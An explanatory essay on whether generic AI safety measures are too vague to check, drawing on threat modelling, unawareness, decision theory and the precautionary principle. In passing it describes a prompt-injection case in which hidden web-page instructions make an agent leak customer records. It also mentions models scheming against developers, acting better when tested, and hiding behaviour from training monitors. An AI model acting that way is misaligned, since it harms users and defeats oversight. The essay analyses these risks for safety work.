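# The objection that generic AI safety measures are too vague to protect against anything

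## Generic safety measures and the two charges against them

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Some of its measures address an identified danger, such as a chatbot that helps a terrorist make a pathogen. Others are generic, and their advocates expect them to work without knowing in advance which failure will occur. Generic measures include human oversight, caution about building or releasing new systems, defence in depth (several safeguards, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail), and resilience (the capacity to absorb a failure and recover from it). These measures appeal most to people who doubt that anyone has listed every way AI could fail.

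Critics argue that generic safety measures are too vague for anyone to check. They also argue that, once made precise, the measures rest on unstated assumptions about the danger and fail against new kinds of danger. Both charges depend on the idea of a threat model, which comes from computer security.

### Threat models

A threat model describes what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, how it would happen and what harm would result. Suppose a company gives an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer as well as produce text) access to the web and to its customer database. An outsider hides instructions in a web page. The agent reads the page, follows the instructions and sends customer records to the outsider's server. Here, the failure is that the agent obeys text it should have treated as data. The cause is an outsider with a motive, the path is the web page, and the harm is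 the leak of customer records.

Security researchers use a stricter form. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives advice on testing defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to make a machine-learning system err. In the paper, a threat model states the conditions under which a defence should hold, and normally consists of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In image recognition, one inequality often defines the capabilities. The attacker may use any altered picture x′ for which D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original picture, D measures the distance between the two pictures, and ε is a small number. If the makers of a defence claim that it holds up to a distance of 1.5, an attack that succeeds at 1.4 breaks it. An attack that succeeds on some other measure of distance is worth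 knowing about, but it does not break the defence, because the makers claimed nothing about that measure.

Writers on AI risk use the term "threat modelling" more loosely, and they disagree about its meaning. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, keep it for cases with an adversary who intends harm. Their general term is "risk modelling", which means laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, then estimating likelihood and severity. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, makes the same distinction because some AI risks have no clear threat actor. The glossary of the European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably. To discuss the dispute over generic measures, "threat modelling" has to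 be used in the wide sense, in which the cause may be a spy or a software bug.

A threat model for AI that does not exist yet also has to assume a system, which the security definition takes for granted because a security engineer usually has one in front of her. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah splits a threat model into a development model, which explains how powerful AI comes about, and a risk model, which explains how that AI then leads to catastrophe.

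A targeted measure is a safety measure designed against one described failure. For the company with the agent, a filter that searches web pages for hidden instructions would be targeted. A generic measure for the same company would be the principle of least privilege, which means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. This is one of several safe design principles that Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) adopt from other safety-critical industries in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. If the agent cannot export records in bulk, the hidden instructions achieve little. The limit also helps if the agent misreads an employee's ordinary request and tries to send the whole database to a supplier. The filter would miss that mistake because no attacker planted any instructions for it to find.

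Much of what the leading AI companies have promised targets specific dangers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that every policy METR studied in 2024 set capability thresholds for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous replication. As a model approaches a threshold, the company commits to stronger security and tighter controls on use. One developer, whose framework is quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), tests whether its model would "uniquely enable" a described threat scenario, which an experiment can at least determine. But Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that while it is feasible to set thresholds for current and near-future models, it is difficult to anticipate which mitigations will suit capabilities far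 beyond them.

### What a measure can leave open

A safety measure can be more or less generic, and it can be generic in some respects but not others. It can leave open the cause of the failure, the form of the harm or the kind of system involved, and it can specify one of these exactly without specifying the others.

The European Code includes measures that specify mainly the harm, mainly the cause, or neither. Companies that sign it commit to reporting serious incidents by a deadline that depends on the harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen for serious damage to health, property or the environment. The cause hardly matters, as long as the company's model led to the harm, directly or indirectly. The Code's provisions against model theft are more specific about the cause. Its glossary describes one class of attacker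 as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to a million euros on the operation and start with no access to the target. The provisions don't need to address what such thieves would do with the model afterwards. The Code also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours, without specifying either the cause or the harm.

All of these measures still specify the kind of system they cover. The Code's safety chapter binds only providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. It does not cover a narrow medical program, even one that fails badly.

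A definition of harm can also specify its size without specifying its form. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of how safety engineering bears on frontier AI, quotes a definition of catastrophe as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths", which would cover such losses however they came about. The same study finds it unclear which hazardous events (its nearest equivalent to threat models) developers should identify, and its example shows that a hazard's cause can be hard to separate from the kind of system involved. Everyone agrees that giving a system the wrong goal is a hazard, but it is unclear whether this is a hazard in every system or only in a superintelligent system that schemes against its operators.

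Chin's scheme makes this partial generality explicit. He characterises AI risks along seven dimensions, including intent, the entity responsible and the number of agents involved, and assigns measures to positions on a dimension instead of to scenarios. For example, he assigns customer identity checks to intentional harm and analysis of past incidents to unintentional harm. An identity check works the same way whether the customer wants a nerve agent or a computer virus, so it is generic across a wide range of crimes, but it does nothing where nobody intends harm.

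### Unawareness and the catch-all

Advocates of generic measures are mainly concerned with failures that nobody has described. Economists and philosophers use the term "unawareness" for not having thought of a possibility, which is different from being uncertain about it. A developer who is uncertain whether its agent will leak data can estimate the probability, but it cannot do so for a failure it has never thought of, however carefully it estimates the probabilities of the failures already on its list.

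*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) illustrates the condition with a story from colonial India. A governor offered a bounty for dead cobras, which worked until people began to breed cobras for the money. Many of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more of them than before. On one reading, the governor was unaware that anyone might breed snakes. Formally, he held beliefs about a set of causal models, each a list of variables with equations for how they depend on one another, and breeding did not affect the number of cobras in any of his models.

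The mathematics shows where ordinary learning gives out. After an observation o, the probability of a model M becomes

P(M | o) = P(M) · P(o | M) / Σ P(M′) · P(o | M′),

where the sum runs over every model the person entertains. If each of those models gives o no chance of happening, the denominator is zero and the formula yields nothing. Halpern and colleagues therefore equip their agent with a second layer of beliefs, which fixes what the agent will come to think after an event it had given zero probability. They are explicit that this describes the agent from outside. The governor himself need have had no plan for the surprise.

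Unawareness in the full sense means that nobody has thought of a danger, so an omission from one threat model is not enough to show it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not do severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly working against its developers. The company's threat model assumed that severe harm requires a model with both awareness of its own situation and stealth. The reviewers drew up their own list of pathways to harm, which added unreliability and a slower route in which staff rely too heavily on today's model and let the company's defences decay, leaving openings for its successor. People had thought of unreliable software long before 2026, so the omission was a gap in one document that outside reviewers could find.

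A list can cover that gap with a catch-all, a single entry called "something not on this list" that stands for every possibility nobody has described. This entry makes the list complete by definition, so the probabilities can add up to one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) discusses a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, which contains something close to a catch-all. It divides the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into the claim that the model would not help attackers who use conventional methods and the claim that it poses no risk of novel attacks. "Novel" here is a catch-all that covers only cyber attacks. Evaluators can test the first claim against known attacks, but they have no list of novel attacks for testing the second.

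Barrett and colleagues calculate that 95 per cent confidence in an argument made of seven independent claims, all of which must hold, requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each claim, since 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. They doubt that anyone can be so sure of judgements about uncertain future events. A catch-all claim among the seven would need the same level of confidence, and it is hard to see what evidence would justify it.

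When researchers discover a new failure mode (a distinct way in which a system or a safeguard can fail), their awareness grows. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defines this as coming to entertain propositions of which one was previously unaware. Unlike ordinary learning, which shifts probability among a fixed list of propositions, awareness growth changes the list, and theorists disagree about how to revise the probabilities of the propositions already on it. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, ask whether the usual Bayesian advice, to hold fixed whatever the new information does not directly affect, still applies. A proposal called reverse Bayesianism says that it does. As Halpern and Piermont (2020) explain it in *Dynamic Awareness*, a person who is aware of two possibilities and becomes aware of a third should keep the relative likelihood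 of the first two. Their own model does not require this. They point out that a mathematician who merely hears of the Riemann hypothesis may change his methods and his beliefs about what is true without learning that any event has occurred.

Suppose an AI laboratory estimates from tests that a data leak is twice as likely as dangerously bad advice. Then somebody suggests that models may behave better when they detect a test. This possibility weakens the evidence for both estimates, even though it is neither a leak nor bad advice and nothing has happened yet. It may weaken the evidence for one much more than for the other, so it would be odd to keep the ratio at two to one.

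Many philosophers think the catch-all is defective and conclude that orthodox Bayesianism, which would need it, cannot handle growth in awareness. De Canson rejects this argument. On her account, awareness grows by refinement, as a person learns to distinguish cases they had previously lumped together. With a catch-all, any new failure mode can be read this way, because it was already included under "something else". It is a separate question whether the catch-all gave that failure mode a useful probability. People do seem to have some grasp of their own ignorance. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, observe that growth in awareness always comes as a surprise, yet people apparently learn to recognise situations in which to expect it.

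### The two charges

The vagueness charge is that generic measures lack operational content, meaning that they don't state what they require clearly enough for an observer to tell whether somebody has done it and whether it worked. For example, if the measure is "Proceed with appropriate caution", a developer that tests a model for a week and one that tests it for a year can both say they complied, and neither can show that the caution made a difference.

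A second story from Halpern and colleagues fits the last point. An imaginary tribe prays before every dawn because its members believe the sun would otherwise not rise. They have never skipped a day, so each sunrise confirms the belief. A company that always applies its general safeguards and has never had a catastrophe may be in a similar position.

The hidden-assumption charge is that generic measures rest on an unstated assumption about the kind of danger and fail against other kinds. For example, a rule that a person must approve each action of an AI agent will protect people only if the danger comes in separate actions, slowly enough for someone to judge them, and if a bad action looks bad. The rule can fail when many actions, each reasonable to approve, together cause a disaster.

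The vagueness charge is that a measure has too little content, while the hidden-assumption charge is that it has more content than its advocates acknowledge. An advocate could answer the vagueness charge without gathering evidence, by writing down a requirement and a test for it. Answering the other charge takes evidence that the measure works on failures unlike the ones its designers had in mind. The two charges cannot both be true of the same formulation of a measure, since a measure with no content has no assumptions to hide. Critics who bring both against human oversight, which European law requires for some AI systems, are usually calling the slogan vague and objecting to hidden assumptions in a specific procedure.

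### The dilemma

Still, the two charges are compatible. Carlini and colleagues write that without a threat model, proposed defences "are often either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". Suppose a company announces that its image classifier is robust, without saying against which attackers. If the claim covers every attacker, it is trivially false, because an attacker with no limits could rewrite the classifier's parameters or replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If the claim covers only some unspecified attackers, the company can dismiss any successful attack as outside the claim.

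Extended from classifiers to generic measures at large, the thought becomes a dilemma:

1. The advocates of a measure either state what would count as its failure or they do not.
2. If they do, they have described a way for things to go wrong and so have adopted a threat model. A test of the measure is then a test against that description, and danger of another kind remains untested.
3. If they do not, no observation could show that the measure had failed, and nobody can check it.

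So no measure can be both generic and checkable. This argument is a reconstruction. Its second step is the hidden-assumption charge in general form. Its third step draws on Carlini and colleagues, who were advising people who build defences and do not suggest that oversight or caution is worthless.

The dilemma depends largely on how little it takes to adopt a threat model. The Code's rule on reporting deaths specifies a harm but not its cause or the path to it. A critic who presses the dilemma must hold that specifying the harm is enough to adopt a threat model. A defender can reply that a threat model has several parts and the rule supplies only one.

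The other point of dispute is transfer, meaning how well a safeguard built or tested on some failures works on different ones. Carlini and colleagues make a point in favor of each side. They argue that if a powerful adversary tries to make a system misbehave and fails, this is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness will not make it misbehave either, so a test against one described danger can provide evidence about dangers nobody described. They also warn that a system that resists small, mathematically bounded changes to an image may not resist more realistic attacks.

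## The case for measures that do not depend on a threat model

Advocates of generic measures point out that researchers keep adding failure modes to their lists, so each earlier list was incomplete. Nobody has good reason to think the current list is complete. A plan that covers only the listed failures therefore leaves any others uncovered, however well it handles those on the list.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes one such addition. A large language model learns by predicting text, so its users can ask it to continue a document they would like to have, such as the report of a research project that starts today and ends in a year. By then, however, the most likely author of the report may be another AI system. The model would then predict what that system would write, and if the system were malign, the users would receive a malign AI's work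 without knowing it. This could happen without anyone attacking the model and without the model having a hostile goal of its own, so a plan that covers only those two threats would miss it. Few people had reason to think of this problem before models of this kind existed.

Safeguards bring failure modes of their own. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, penalising a model whenever a monitor finds bad behaviour during training may lead the model to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. DeepMind's researchers sort risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (harms from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault), but state that these four areas are not exhaustive. They also think that if AI went in a single step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human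 economic activity obsolete, developers would very likely fail to foresee some major problem.

A list can grow longer without more dangers going uncovered, because some additions only divide an existing entry. DeepMind's researchers define misalignment broadly enough to include deception, scheming and loss of control. A newly described kind of deception might therefore lengthen the list even though the company's measures against misalignment would already cover it. The defenders' argument depends on there being failures that existing measures would not stop, and the length of the list does not show how many of those there are.

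Still, it is reasonable to expect some surprises. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson give the example of solar radiation management, a technique that could reduce climate change. Even its proponents admit that science cannot yet predict the consequences of using it globally, so anyone deciding whether to use it should expect surprises. Steele and Stefánsson argue that standard Bayesian theory needs only modest changes to describe a person who expects them. They mainly aim to assess whether such a person is rational, and they do not promise principles that would be wise to apply in every case. Their work therefore supports the defenders' premise that we should expect surprises more than it supports the defenders' case for generic measures.

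### How much probability a new possibility deserves

In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), Karni and Vierø proposed that discovering a new possibility should leave the relative odds of the old ones unchanged. If the new possibility receives probability δ, the probability of each old possibility s changes from p(s) to (1 − δ)p(s).

Suppose an AI laboratory is estimating what its most serious incident of the coming year will be. It assigns a probability of 20 per cent to a data leak, 10 per cent to dangerously bad advice, and 70 per cent to no serious incident. Then somebody thinks of a new kind of failure. The table shows two ways to adjust the probabilities to include it.

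| Possibility | Before | After, if δ = 0.1 | After, if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 20% | 18% | 10% |
| Bad advice | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| No serious incident | 70% | 63% | 35% |
| New failure | not considered | 10% | 50% |

A leak remains twice as likely as bad advice in both cases, so both satisfy the rule, but they would justify very different safety budgets. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) quotes Karni and Vierø's acknowledgement that their theory "does not predict the probability of the new events".

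Chakravarty and colleagues show that if the outcomes of different acts are statistically independent, the probability of the newly discovered outcome is enough to determine all the others. But they assume that the person learns this probability as part of the discovery, which is only sometimes realistic. One of their examples of growing awareness is the discovery in the late 2000s that American football can cause a degenerative brain disease. Medical researchers who find such a link can count cases, but a researcher who thinks of a new way for AI to fail usually has no cases from which to estimate its probability.

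Steele and Stefánsson deny even that the old odds must stay fixed. On their account, a discovery replaces the old set of possibilities with a new one and changes how a person understands the propositions she already had, so the beliefs it affects cannot be clearly separated from the rest. This disagreement matters little to the defenders of generic measures, because neither side offers a rule for how probable the new failure is, or for how probable the catch-all was before the discovery.

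### Known and unforeseen failures compared

Some simple algebra shows what the defenders need. Let K be the probability of a catastrophe from a known failure mode and U the probability of one from an unforeseen failure mode. An organisation can afford one of two measures, which cost the same, and all the catastrophes would be equally harmful. The targeted measure removes a share t of K and does nothing about U. The generic measure removes a share a of K and a share b of U. The generic measure is better when

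aK + bU > tK, or equivalently U/K > (t − a)/b.

If the targeted measure removes 80 per cent of the known risk and the generic one removes 30 per cent of both known and unforeseen risk (t = 0.8, a = b = 0.3), the generic measure removes more risk in total only if U is more than 1.67 times K. With a known risk of 3 per cent, the unforeseen risk would have to exceed 5 per cent. If U equals K and a is still 0.3, b must exceed 0.5. The generic measure would then have to work much better on failures nobody has thought of than on the ones its designers could study, which is hard to believe of most measures.

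The case for generic measures is stronger once a targeted measure is in place. Let K and U both be 10 per cent. If a developer adopts only one measure, the targeted one removes 8 percentage points of risk and the generic one removes 6. But once the targeted measure has cut the known risk to 2 per cent, a second targeted measure that is equally effective against the remainder removes only 1.6 points. The generic measure removes 30 per cent of both the remaining 2 and the untouched 10, or 3.6 points in total, assuming it stops the same share of the known failures that got past the first measure. So a developer that has dealt with the obvious dangers may have good reason to spend its next dollar on generic measures, even if it was right to put targeted ones first.

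But targeted measures may also help against unforeseen failures, as Carlini and colleagues' point about powerful adversaries suggests. If the targeted measure removes a tenth of U, the threshold in the original comparison rises from 1.67 to 0.5/(0.3 − 0.1) = 2.5.

Both charges against generic measures concern a and b. The vagueness charge is that these shares have no defined values, because no one can estimate the effect of "appropriate caution" until someone states what it consists of. A critic who makes the hidden-assumption charge accepts that researchers could measure a by staging known failures, but denies that they can infer b from it. Setting a equal to b, as above, assumes what this critic disputes. If b is only 0.1, U must be more than five times K, and if b is zero, the generic measure is the worse choice however large U is.

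Both sides also have trouble estimating U. A developer that relies only on targeted measures is in effect assuming that bU is small, but it has no better estimate of U than anyone else.

### Precaution as a rule for people who expect surprises

*Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012) offers a way to decide without a value for U. The precautionary principle, best known from environmental policy, calls for protective measures even before scientists have fully established a danger. Grant and Quiggin treat it as a heuristic that rules out some options before a person picks the one with the highest expected payoff from the rest. They justify the heuristic by the person's own experience. If she has discovered in the past that she had overlooked relevant possibilities, and has never found the opposite, her experience supports the claim that she is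 overlooking some now. One past surprise is enough to meet this standard, and Grant and Quiggin accept that it yields no well-defined probability.

Their worked example is a project with a possible environmental hazard, but it applies equally well to releasing an AI agent. Suppose, with numbers invented to satisfy their conditions, that releasing the agent brings a benefit of 10, and that the only flaw its developer knows about has a 50 per cent chance of causing damage of 8. The developer expects to gain 10 − 4 = 6 and releases the agent. But there is a 40 per cent chance that the agent instead has a much worse flaw, with a 50 per cent chance of causing damage of 100. The true expected value of release is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (10 − 50) = −12.4.

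A study that lowers the payoff by 1 would reveal which flaw the agent has. Someone who knew the whole situation would run the study and release the agent only if the flaw was the ordinary one, for an expected gain of 0.6 × 6 − 1 = 2.6. The developer sees no point in the study because, in its model, the result could not change the decision, so the study would only lower the payoff by 1.

Grant and Quiggin show that no heuristic can beat maximising expected payoff when judged by the model a person already has, and most will do worse. A heuristic can look better only to someone who is aware of more possibilities, such as an outside adviser or the same person years later. Anyone who scores a generic measure only against the listed threat models will therefore tend to undervalue it.

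Grant and Quiggin formulate the principle in two ways. The strong form excludes every option open to unfavourable surprises whenever there is a secure option, meaning one not open to any surprises. Under this form, the developer would not release the agent and would end up with 0, far better than −12.4. But the strong form also forbids the study, since that could end in a loss of 1. They find this perverse, and their modified form permits a risky option if a fallback limits the possible loss. Here, the developer could run the study and still choose not to release. They prove that the modified form does better than the strong one whenever an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not. With the numbers above, it does better until the chance of the graver flaw reaches five in six.

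However, this argument depends heavily on Grant and Quiggin's assumption that the study will reveal the hazard if there is one. If the study sometimes missed the graver flaw, it would have to catch about 84 per cent of such cases before paying for it was better than never releasing the agent. An AI developer has no obvious way to establish that its tests would catch 84 per cent of the flaws nobody has thought of, so the objection about hidden assumptions applies here too.

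It can also be hard to tell which option is secure. Steele and Stefánsson describe the building of Iceland's first hydropower plant in 1904, when some people considered imported coal a viable alternative. Coal was the most common energy source in Europe, and the decision-makers did not know about its effect on the climate. A cautious official could easily have thought coal was the secure option, though it had worse unforeseen effects. Unfamiliar options can also turn out well. In the 1920s, Australians released a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and it eradicated the plant. The strong form would probably have forbidden that release, along with other introductions of species in Australia that turned out badly.

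Grant and Quiggin's case is more persuasive when a regulator makes the decision. Suppose the developer keeps the benefits of release while the public bears the damage. If the regulator approves any product without a known hazard, a developer that suspects a problem has no reason to pay for a study, because the study could only lead to rejection. A regulator that instead rejects every product submitted without a study forces the developer to pay for one or give up. Precaution then amounts to placing the burden of proof on the developer. An observer can tell whether the regulator follows this rule even though it specifies no hazard, which partly answers the charge of vagueness.

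### Defences that leave the cause open

Google DeepMind applies similar thinking to misalignment, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. The first line of defence is to train a model that is not misaligned. The second has to prevent severe harm if the first fails. In this approach, known as AI control, engineers treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

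The second line does not depend on why the model is misaligned. DeepMind's researchers use "knowingly" very broadly, to cover both a model with an instinctive bias and a model that learned in training to regard a harmful action as good. Restricting access would help in either case. In the comparison above, the second line could reduce U, but mainly the part that consists of unforeseen causes of misalignment.

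DeepMind's researchers say they also assume that general capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps, so that they can test their defences and find flawed assumptions along the way. They do not try to protect against arbitrarily capable systems, and they leave novel risks from superintelligence to future work. They expect that each structural risk will often need its own approach, so they do not advocate generic measures for every danger.

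In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad portfolio of defences that extends beyond the model and its developer. Alignment is only one part of it, and they call resilience the most neglected part. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that does not depend on aligning every model or keeping dangerous ones from spreading. This argument applies even to familiar crimes, provided that a criminal can get hold of a model without safeguards, so it does not depend on unforeseen kinds of failure.

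One such measure in DeepMind's plan is to use AI to patch vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit them. Patching helps regardless of who the attacker is or which model they use, but only against attacks through software. "Resilience" as a general aim is much vaguer. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation to "societal resilience". Kapoor and colleagues announce a new research organisation in their essay, and one of its tasks is to propose ways to improve resilience.

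## Whether caution says what to do

Lawyers and philosophers were arguing over vague calls for caution long before AI companies issued any. They were debating the precautionary principle, which goes back at least to German environmental legislation of the 1970s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the two best-known wordings. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists, is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

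### The charge that the principle gives no guidance

In 1991 the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky wrote that the precautionary principle was "too vague to serve as a regulatory standard". According to *Defending the precautionary principle against three criticisms* (Ahteensuu, 2007), his reason was that it does not specify how much caution to take. A regulator who asks a chemical company for one more test and a regulator who closes the company's factory can both claim to follow the principle. Bodansky thought it could still serve as a general goal, which officials would apply at their discretion.

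Derek Turner and Lauren Hartzell were harsher in 2004. They complained that the Wingspread Statement leaves out who must pay for precaution, what counts as a threat of harm, how much precaution is too much, and what to do when concern for the environment conflicts with concern for human health. They also thought better drafting would not help, because any version precise enough to follow would no longer be plausible.

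The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that regulation creates risks of its own, so a strong version of the precautionary principle, one that demands precaution against every serious hazard, forbids the same regulation that it requires. The philosopher Gary Comstock likewise concluded that the principle commits its followers both to developing genetically modified crops and to not developing them. The crops might damage ecosystems, for example, but without them people might go hungry. Inaction has risks too, and Sunstein wrote that the principle threatens to paralyse its users by "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between".

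### Making a vague version precise

*Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) concedes much of Bodansky's complaint. Defenders of the principle can reply that other rules are no clearer, such as the rule that regulators should reduce risks only where science justifies it. The paper considers this defence weak because it gives no reason to replace those rules with precaution, and the older rules have an advantage in that courts and agencies have spent years interpreting them.

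They respond by writing a better version of the principle. They set aside wordings like Rio's, which only restrict the arguments people may use. A government could obey Rio by never citing scientific uncertainty as an excuse, and still do nothing for some other reason. Most wordings that prescribe action share four parts: a threat, uncertainty about it, an action, and a command to take the action. Making the principle usable therefore requires specifying which hazards it covers, how much evidence triggers it, which measures it calls for, and whether those measures are mandatory or only permitted.

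The same method works on "Proceed with appropriate caution". Suppose a rule for AI agents covers one threat, the irreversible loss of customers' data. If an agent deletes a file against instructions in even one test, the law requires the developer to remove its permission to delete anything until an outside laboratory has run a thousand tests without a repeat. This rule is no longer vague, because an inspector could tell whether the developer had complied, though a thousand tests may be far too many or far too few.

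However, two precise rules can both reasonably be called cautious and still conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody fully understands why. Some scientists think adding iron acetate would save the lake, some think it will recover anyway, and others think it will die whatever anyone does. The death of the lake has a value of −12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water has a value of −5.

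| | The treatment works | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The maximin rule selects the option with the least bad worst outcome. Here that means doing nothing, since −12 is better than −17. The minimax regret rule selects the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available choice. Adding the chemical can fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by as much as 7, so this rule favours adding the chemical. Philosophers have proposed each rule as an interpretation of the precautionary principle. Anyone could check whether the lake's managers had followed maximin or minimax regret, but an instruction to "take precautions" would allow them either to add the chemical or to do nothing.

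Sandin and colleagues also answer the charge that the principle is absolutist, meaning that it forces people to guard against extremely unlikely harms. They imagine a food colouring that gives each consumer a lifetime cancer risk of one in 10¹⁹. On an absolutist reading, regulators would have to ban it. They reply that the principle requires nothing without particular evidence of a hazard, and that regulators can combine it with a *de minimis* rule of ignoring probabilities below some cutoff. An official then has to judge only whether the probability is below the cutoff, which takes less information than estimating the probability. From 1985, Swedish chemicals law set its trigger for precautionary measures in words instead of numbers, requiring a "reasonable scientific foundation", which courts can interpret much as they interpret other legal standards.

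Ahteensuu offers a different defence, based on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that a legal principle gives officials a reason to favour one decision without dictating it. If this kind of vagueness disqualified a principle, Ahteensuu argues, most legal principles would have to go too. This is a good reply to someone who wants the precautionary principle removed from the law. It is a weaker defence of generic AI safety measures. Their critics want to know whether anyone has followed a measure and whether it worked, and an official who only has to take precaution into account can comply by adding a sentence to a report.

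### Steel's answer to the dilemma

Together, the complaints about emptiness and paralysis form what Steel calls the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. On a weak reading, the principle means only that uncertainty does not justify inaction in the face of a serious threat, which is true but trivial. On a strong reading, it requires precaution against every scientifically plausible and serious hazard, so it often rules out its own recommendations.

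Steel thinks earlier defenses of the precautionary principle fail. A *de minimis* rule, which ignores harms below some cutoff of probability, fails whenever the precaution's own possible harm is likely enough to pass the cutoff, because the principle then supports both taking the precaution and not taking it. Stephen Gardiner restricted the principle to cases where maximin is plausible. In these cases nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution guarantees an acceptable result, people care little about gains beyond that, and the alternatives could end in disaster. Steel objects that such cases are too easy, since many rival rules would give the same advice and critics would say that nobody disputes it. Real policy usually involves hard trade-offs, and Gardiner's version offers little help with those.

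In Steel's account, every application of the principle has three adjustable parts: the kind of damage that would justify precaution (the harm condition), how good the evidence must be (the knowledge condition), and the precaution itself. One version would ban any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. Another would require some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, and would then replace the activity with an alternative if feasible.

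Decision-makers choosing a version of the precautionary principle should avoid any that makes scientific uncertainty a reason for endless delay. They should also keep the precaution proportional to the threat. Steel divides proportionality into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the cheaper of the consistent precautions.

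For example, climate change could severely harm many millions of people, while an effective carbon tax would cost an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent of world output by 2050. Suppose a precautionary rule's harm condition is catastrophe and its knowledge condition is solid scientific evidence. Climate change meets both conditions, but the tax does not meet the harm condition, because a loss of that size is expensive without being catastrophic. The rule therefore recommends the tax without also ruling it out. If mere possibility were enough to meet the knowledge condition, the rule would also prohibit the tax, since someone can always imagine it leading to an economic collapse and a war.

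This convincingly answers Sunstein, because it discards the versions of the principle that forbid their own precautions and leaves others that still recommend something. It only partly answers Turner and Hartzell, because a person who counted a loss of 1 per cent of world output as a catastrophe would reject the same tax under the same version. Narrowing the dispute to the meaning of "catastrophe" is progress, but someone still has to decide what counts as one, because the principle does not.

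### Whether the harm condition brings back a threat model

People who expect dangers that nobody has described need to know how much description these repairs require. A harm condition alone requires little. "Irreversible damage" specifies a kind of harm but not its cause or how it would happen, and the same is true of the European Code's deadline for reporting deaths.

The knowledge condition is more demanding. To have evidence that an activity leads to a harm, a person normally needs to have some causal link in mind, even an unproven one. David Resnik's version of the principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, calls for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. He judges plausibility by qualities such as coherence, explanatory power and precedent, and it is hard to see how a threat could have these before anyone has described it. Sandin and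 colleagues answer the charge of absolutism by requiring some evidence of a possible hazard, which has the same drawback because nobody has any particular evidence of an unforeseen failure mode. These defenders save the principle from paralysis by restricting it to dangers that someone has at least outlined, and such an outline is a large part of a threat model.

A knowledge condition could refer to a track record instead. For example, a law might require a company to wait three months before releasing a model if each of its last three models behaved harmfully in a way its tests had not predicted. An inspector could check every part of this rule, and the rule doesn't specify how harm would occur. The reasoning behind it is similar to Grant and Quiggin's argument that people who have often been surprised should expect more surprises. But the rule still depends on the assumptions that the next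 surprise will come from a released model and that waiting three months would help to find it. It must also pass Steel's consistency test. If long waits had an equally bad record of surprises, the same reasoning would count against waiting.

### The July letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that soon had more than a thousand signatures. They wrote that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They thought society "may need the option to buy time", and asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning deliberately controlling its speed.

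The letter names a threat and openly admits that the threat is uncertain, which covers two of Sandin's four parts. The action is much less definite, and the command is only a request to one government. An outsider could check whether the United States had backed an international effort to build tools for pacing AI, but not whether anyone was pacing it, because the letter doesn't specify a speed, a trigger for slowing down or a body that would decide. These omissions are easier to forgive than they would be in a regulation, because the signatories wanted the means to slow down and were not yet asking anyone to do it.

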